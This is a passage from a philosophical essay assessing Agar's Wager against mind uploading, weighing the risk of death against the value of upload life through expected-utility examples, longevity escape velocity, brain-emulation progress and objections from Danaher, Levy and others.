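Settling on a theory of personal identity wouldn't remove all doubt. Chalmers cites the 2009 PhilPapers survey, which asked about teletransportation. Among respondents who thought identity depends on psychological continuity, 67% called it survival and 22% called it death. Among supporters of the biological view, 70% called it death.

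Mandik (2015), in *Metaphysical Daring as a Posthuman Survival Strategy*, lists Chalmers and Mark Walker as optimists about uploading, and Massimo Pigliucci, Joseph Corabi and Susan Schneider as pessimists. He finds the two sides equally compelling. In favour of survival, he suggests that a person might be something abstract, like a novel. William Gibson's *Neuromancer* remains the same novel however many copies are printed. Corabi and Schneider object that such a view "violates deep intuitions we have about the nature of persons". Mandik answers that nobody can independently check whether those intuitions are reliable. That is a fair point, but optimists also rely on intuition when they say that replacing 1% of a brain cannot kill anyone.

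Mandik tries to get around the stalemate by arguing that believing in survival through uploading gives people a kind of Darwinian fitness, whether or not the belief is true. In a novel by Greg Egan, the people who refuse to upload die when radiation destroys all life on Earth. But Mandik's argument doesn't help someone facing Agar's choice, who wants to know whether they themselves will survive, not just whether beings who share their beliefs will.

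Levy raises a different doubt about outcome D. He questions whether you would be dead if your upload were unconscious. As Danaher reports, Levy appeals to a modified version of the organism view, on which you continue to exist as long as the underlying biological organism does. This puzzles both Agar and Danaher, because destructive uploading replaces the organism with something that isn't biological. Danaher adds that permanently losing consciousness might be bad enough to avoid even if you still existed. That seems to be the better answer to Levy, because the Wager depends on how much you would lose, whether or not we call it death.

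### Machines that might have minds

Agar (2019) argues in *How to Treat Machines that Might Have Minds* that the same reasoning applies to how we should treat intelligent machines. He imagines that you meet Sam on a dating site, get on well for months, and then discover that Sam is an android with a computer for a brain. You have a credence of 0.7 that Sam has a mind, which leaves a 0.3 chance that you will spend your life with a partner who cannot feel anything for you. Agar compares this to hiring a private detective who reports a 0.7 chance that your spouse's affection is sincere, and suspects that many people would find this much uncertainty unacceptable.

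In another of Agar's cases, a researcher wants to dismantle a talking machine called Alex and has a credence of 0.7 that machines cannot think. Agar says there is then a 0.3 chance that dismantling Alex is morally equivalent to murder. He compares the researcher to a restaurateur who poisons three plates of pasta out of ten and serves one at random. But Agar accepts that some risks are too small to matter. He says that if you have a credence of 0.001 that a tree suffers when you cut it down, you can generally ignore the possibility.

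The paper also suggests a reply to Chalmers's claim that neurons and silicon are equally mysterious. Your own case gives you some reason to believe that a biological brain is enough for consciousness, but you have no such evidence about computers. Agar therefore thinks that if a scan found a computer in your partner's head, you should become less confident that your partner has feelings.

But he gives more weight to behaviour than he did in 2011, when he compared the persuasiveness of uploads to a subprime lender's assurances about mortgage repayments. He now argues that if we built a machine that behaves just like an intelligent human, everyone who isn't already certain should become more confident that machines can think. Even a follower of Searle might lower their credence that no computer can think from 0.7 to 0.65. Such a machine would rule out the possibility that computers can neither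 think nor behave as if they do, which makes the remaining possibilities more probable. People who had expected mindless machines to imitate us perfectly would have less reason to change their minds.

Machines like this may well exist before anyone can upload, so people who face the choice might be more confident in strong AI than Agar's first readers were. If their credence that an upload would be conscious rises from 0.8 to 0.85, and they still give it a 0.7 chance of being the same person, the risk of death falls from 44% to about 40%. Even if they become certain that uploads are conscious, the risk is still 30%, because a perfect copy would behave just as the person would, so its behavior couldn't show whether the person had survived.

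## What uploading would cost and what it would add

A 30% risk of death is worth taking only if life as an upload would be worth more than about 1.4 times the life you would have if you refused. A healthy person with centuries ahead might reasonably doubt that any life could be that much better, but someone who expects to die tomorrow has much less reason to. Agar therefore has to say who will face the choice and what they could lose.

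### The life people would give up

Agar expects people who could upload to have a great deal to lose, because he thinks medicine will probably reach longevity escape velocity (LEV) before uploading is possible. LEV, an idea from Aubrey de Grey, is the point at which new therapies add years of life faster than the years pass. Reaching it doesn't require final cures for heart disease, cancer or Alzheimer's. If a treatment gave a 70-year-old another 15 years, researchers would have those 15 years to find the next treatment. De Grey thinks that anyone alive at that point, with access to all the therapies, should expect to live for about a thousand years.

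Agar doesn't vouch for this forecast. He says his argument requires only that LEV will probably come before uploading, which he considers harder. Uploading would require a complete neuroscience and complete knowledge of how to turn everything relevant in the brain into computation.

Recent work on brain emulation supports Agar's view that uploading would be difficult. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on it. Researchers have mapped the wiring of several adult fruit-fly brains, but they have never recorded every signal from more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once. They can't yet work out how neurons behave from the wiring alone, and they don't know which biological details an emulation needs. The cost of reconstructing a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 in the first worm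 to about $100 in young zebrafish. Even at $100 each, reconstructing the roughly 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion.

In March 2026, the company Eon Systems demonstrated a model of a fruit fly's 139,255 neurons controlling a simulated body. The fly walks, turns and grooms its antennae. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) explains that it can't form memories because the model has no rules for changing its connections. A human upload with the same defect would remember nothing that happened after the transfer.

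A team at Stanford hopes to build a digital twin of the human brain from five years of new data, but The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports doubts about whether this is feasible or useful. A model can also match what a brain does without working the same way. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on somebody's diary. If you asked it about a childhood event the diary left out, it would probably make something up.

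But nobody has reached longevity escape velocity (LEV) either. The longest recorded human life is still that of Jeanne Calment, who died in 1997 at 122. Slow progress on uploading makes Agar's order of events more likely only if medicine doesn't stall as well.

The philosopher Michael Hauskeller thinks Agar needs more than this. In a review of *Humanity's End*, quoted in the LessWrong post about Agar's paper, he objects that refusing to upload is no safe bet, since the point of uploading is to escape the death that every organic body faces. He finds it "curiously techno-optimistic" of Agar to rely on other ways of extending life. That reliance is also awkward because de Grey is one of the four advocates of enhancement the book sets out to answer.

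In 2011, Danaher wrote in Philosophical Disquisitions that LEV only had to be more probable than the combination of uploading and strong AI, not probable in itself. By 2014 he doubted that this was enough. He argued there that people who can upload will either have LEV or not, and if they don't, it makes no difference to them that LEV once looked likely to come first.

Danaher is right about this. Suppose LEV has a 20% chance of arriving this century and uploading has a 5% chance, and that the two are independent. LEV is then four times as likely as uploading, but in 80% of the futures in which people can upload, they don't have LEV. Agar needs a stronger claim, that a society able to upload people would almost certainly have LEV too. A complete understanding of the brain would presumably help treat brain diseases, but it might do little for cancer.

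Danaher also considers whether Agar might be advising people without LEV to take whatever life-extending treatment they can get and hope that better ones follow. Suppose such a treatment gives a 30% chance of reaching LEV and otherwise adds only a few months. If life with LEV is worth 100 and the extra months almost nothing, refusing to upload is worth about 30. If life as an upload is worth 110, uploading is the better bet as long as its risk of death is below about 73%.

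Under LEV, people who refused to upload would no longer die of disease, but they could still die in accidents. If their risk of dying were one in a thousand each year, they could expect to live about another 1,000 years. Uploads might live longer, since Mandik notes that they could make frequent backups. If backups cut the yearly risk to one in ten thousand, uploads could expect about 10,000 years. If ten times as many years were worth ten times as much, people should upload as long as the risk that uploading would kill them was below 90%. The long lives that Agar expects therefore support his argument only if each extra century is worth less than the one before.

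### When there is little left to lose

Agar accepts that uploading could be rational for some people with untreatable diseases, a point he credits to the philosopher Mark Walker. This is a large exception to his argument. Suppose a patient's remaining life is worth 1, life as an upload 100 and death 0. Uploading is then the better bet if her chance of surviving it is above 1%, so she should upload even if she is 98% sure that it would kill her.

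The philosopher Sebastian Gäb, in *Should You Upload Your Mind?* (2023), gives the same advice without using any figures. He imagines a patient on the last day of his life. A visitor offers, for a small fee, to scan the patient's brain and run his mind on a cloud server. Gäb thinks nobody knows whether the patient would go on having experiences there, because we have no theory of what makes an experience one person's rather than another's. His answer to whether the patient should upload is "Probably yes", because the patient has nothing to lose. Gäb is at least as unsure as Agar that people would survive uploading, but he is advising somebody with much less at stake.

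A dying patient does have something to lose if an upload's life could be worse than death. Whoever controls the server could copy the patient's mind and mistreat the copies. Suppose surviving as an upload brings a 90% chance of a life worth 100 and a 10% chance of one worth −1,000. The average is −10, so the patient should refuse, however likely she is to survive.

In *Killed by bad philosophy*, the neuroscientist Kenneth Hayworth (2010) tells a story about a man who dies because he refuses surgery. The man has an aneurysm deep in his brain that is about to burst. Surgeons could reach it by cooling his brain to 10°C and stopping his blood flow for an hour, which would also stop all communication between his neurons. He has read that the conscious self emerges from the brain's activity, so he refuses, believing he would never come back. A week later the aneurysm bursts and kills him. Surgeons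 have used this procedure since the late 1950s, and patients recover. Hayworth thinks our grandchildren will judge us as the man's son judges him, because we could preserve our brains in plastic now and upload them around 2100.

The story shows that bad arguments against a procedure can kill people. It doesn't show that uploading would save anyone, because the surgical patients wake up with the brains they had before, so their recovery isn't evidence about whether a computer can be conscious. In Hayworth's own example of uploading, set in 2110, a woman walks into a hospital, where surgeons pump chemical fixatives through her blood vessels, harden her brain in resin, slice it and scan the slices. Unlike the man with the aneurysm, she has no illness that Hayworth mentions. If she is healthy, she is the kind of person Agar's Wager is meant to dissuade.

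### How much better an upload's life would be

To argue that such a person would gain little, Agar compares two lottery tickets. One gives a one-in-ten chance of winning $1 million, and the other a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning $100 million. Both have an expected payout of $100,000, but he thinks most of us would prefer the first. A million dollars would buy many of the things we want, such as a Porsche or a cottage for our parents. The larger prize would add things like a luxury apartment in Paris, but it isn't a hundred times better. Agar thinks radical enhancement is like the larger prize, because more modest enhancements would already give people long, healthy lives and let them learn languages easily.

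Expected utility can explain this preference without any special dislike of risk, because it allows for each extra dollar being worth less to you the more money you have. If $1 million has a utility of 1 for you and $100 million has a utility of 10, the first ticket has an expected utility of 0.1 and the second only 0.01.

Risk aversion can also mean preferring a safer option even when a riskier one has higher expected utility. Danaher complains in Philosophical Disquisitions that Agar seems to bring in this kind of caution too, which would mean replacing the rule that people should maximise expected utility. The change would help Agar's argument. If refusing is worth 100, surviving as an upload 110 and death 0, the ordinary rule favours uploading at a 5% risk of death. A cautious rule might square the 95% chance of survival before multiplying it by 110. Uploading would then score about 99,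 less than refusing. The highest acceptable risk would fall from about 9% to just under 5%.

But Agar would have to show that people ought to be this cautious. Danaher asks whether Agar is predicting how people will choose or telling them how they should. Many people avoid large risks, but that doesn't make it irrational to take one.

The lottery's odds are also very different from the Wager's. The second ticket is a hundred times less likely to win than the first, so its prize has to be worth a hundred times as much to make up for it. For someone whose only doubt is Agar's 20% chance that computers can't think, an upload's life would have to be worth only 1.25 times as much as the alternative. A reader could easily agree with Agar about the tickets and still think an upload's life could be that much better.

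Agar also expects little benefit from uploading because he thinks we have few desires that only radical enhancement would satisfy. Desires motivate people to act, he says, and there is little anyone can do about radical enhancement now beyond reading Kurzweil's book. Kurzweil himself is a counterexample, since according to Mandik he follows an intense daily regimen of vitamins and other supplements in the hope of living long enough to see the singularity. People can also want things they can do nothing about, as the families of missing sailors do.

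More boldly, Agar claims that an upload's life might be worse by our current standards. We want to protect our children and live up to our moral and political ideals. A far more intelligent mind might be able to do these things but no longer want to. Agar suspects that most parents would find it as chilling to stop caring about their children's welfare as to become unable to protect them. In his reply to Levy, which Danaher describes in Philosophical Disquisitions, Agar adds that if minds expand as Kurzweil hopes, they might merge into something like a hive and lose much of their individuality.

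Agar worries about enormous increases in intelligence, though, and people could upload without becoming much cleverer. Danaher makes this point too, but asks whether such a life would differ from an enhanced biological one. It might at least be much longer, because uploaded minds could be backed up.

Long biological lives could also change people's values. A 900-year-old may no longer care about the causes she would have died for at 40. If losing our present concerns counts against uploading, it should also count against the thousand-year life that Agar offers instead.

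### Whose standpoint counts

Levy objects that Agar changes standpoint partway through the argument. As Danaher explains for the IEET, Agar takes the standpoint of future people, who already have long and healthy lives, when he measures what they would lose, but takes ours when he measures what they would gain. A long and healthy life may seem to us almost as good as life could get, but people who are used to one may want more. Levy compares a guaranteed £1 million with a 1% chance of £150 million. Most people would take the million, but a multimillionaire might hardly notice it and prefer the gamble.

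Agar had already considered a rich bettor, writing that Donald Trump might prefer the long shot at $100 million because $1 million would buy him almost nothing worthwhile. He replied that people can't adopt the standpoint of a super-intelligence before they become one, and that merely imagining it won't motivate them. This doesn't answer Levy's objection, which is about people who are still biological but have already enhanced themselves.

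But Levy's example has its own problem, because the multimillionaire keeps his fortune if he loses the gamble, whereas an enhanced person who uploads and dies loses everything. For the cases to match, the multimillionaire would have to bet his whole fortune, and the larger it was, the more reason he would have to decline. Levy is right that Agar should judge gains and losses from the same standpoint. People with better lives do have higher standards for what counts as a gain, but they also have more to lose, so taking their standpoint doesn't obviously favour uploading.

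Nobody can upload yet, so the current choice is whether to fund research on it. Levy argues that funding it could make sense even for people with no wish to upload, because they might come to want it later, just as a man in his early fifties might learn bridge without any interest in the game, hoping to enjoy it when he retires. According to Philosophical Disquisitions, Agar replies that the man is preparing for a recognisably human future that he will be there to enjoy, whereas the future after uploading might not be recognisably human, and the person who uploads might not be there to enjoy it.

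That is a good reason to treat uploading differently from bridge, but people who fund the research don't have to upload. They would be paying for an option that Agar accepts some dying people could rationally take. A better reason for him to oppose the research is that he expects plenty of healthy people to upload, even though he thinks it irrational.

### Keeping the original brain

All of this assumes that people must give up a living brain to upload. But according to the LessWrong post about Agar's paper, we can expect uploading to be either non-destructive or done after death. If a scan left the brain unharmed, people who uploaded would lose almost nothing even if Searle were right. They might not gain much either, because the person in the original body would still be mortal and the upload might be somebody else.

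Uploading after death is closer to what scientists can do now. Zanichelli and colleagues explain that researchers map a brain's connections by chemically fixing the brain after the animal has died, then cutting it into slices often just tens of nanometres thick. Scans that leave the brain intact can't pick out single neurons. Cryonics organisations, which freeze people in the hope that someone will later revive them, already wait for death. The LessWrong post points out that they refuse people who die by suicide, so their customers gamble only after living out their lives.

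Agar's table has no row for people who wait until they die to upload. They would give up none of their biological lives, so even a 99% chance that uploading wouldn't save them would be no reason to avoid it, unless they feared a life worse than death. Waiting is a better plan than immediate destructive uploading for almost anyone in good health.

Waiting to upload works less well for people whose brains are failing. Suppose a woman with early dementia has five good years left, worth 5, and life as an upload would be worth 100. She has a 40% chance of surviving if she uploads now, but only 30% if she waits until the disease has destroyed more of her brain. Uploading now is worth 40, while waiting is worth 5 + 30, or 35. People who have reached longevity escape velocity (LEV) might have a different problem, because they would die mainly in accidents, which might leave no brain to scan.

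Agar objects to keeping the original alive because he thinks uploads and biological humans would come into conflict. This objection doesn't depend on whether uploads are conscious, since an unconscious machine could be just as powerful. He cites Francis Fukuyama, who asked what would happen to political rights if we could breed some people "with saddles on their backs" and others "with boots and spurs". James Hughes is more hopeful, arguing that a democracy could treat all persons equally however much they differ in power. Agar thinks this might work if the gap between enhanced and unenhanced people were moderate and fairly constant. He doubts that equal treatment would last if uploads became exponentially more powerful while biological humans stayed much the same.

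These fears can also count in favour of uploading. One person's refusal won't stop others from uploading, and if Agar is right about what follows, those who refuse will have to live beside minds whose abilities increasingly exceed their own. Suppose this reduces the value of refusing from 100 to 60, while surviving as an upload is still worth 110. The highest risk of death worth taking then rises from about 9% to about 45%.
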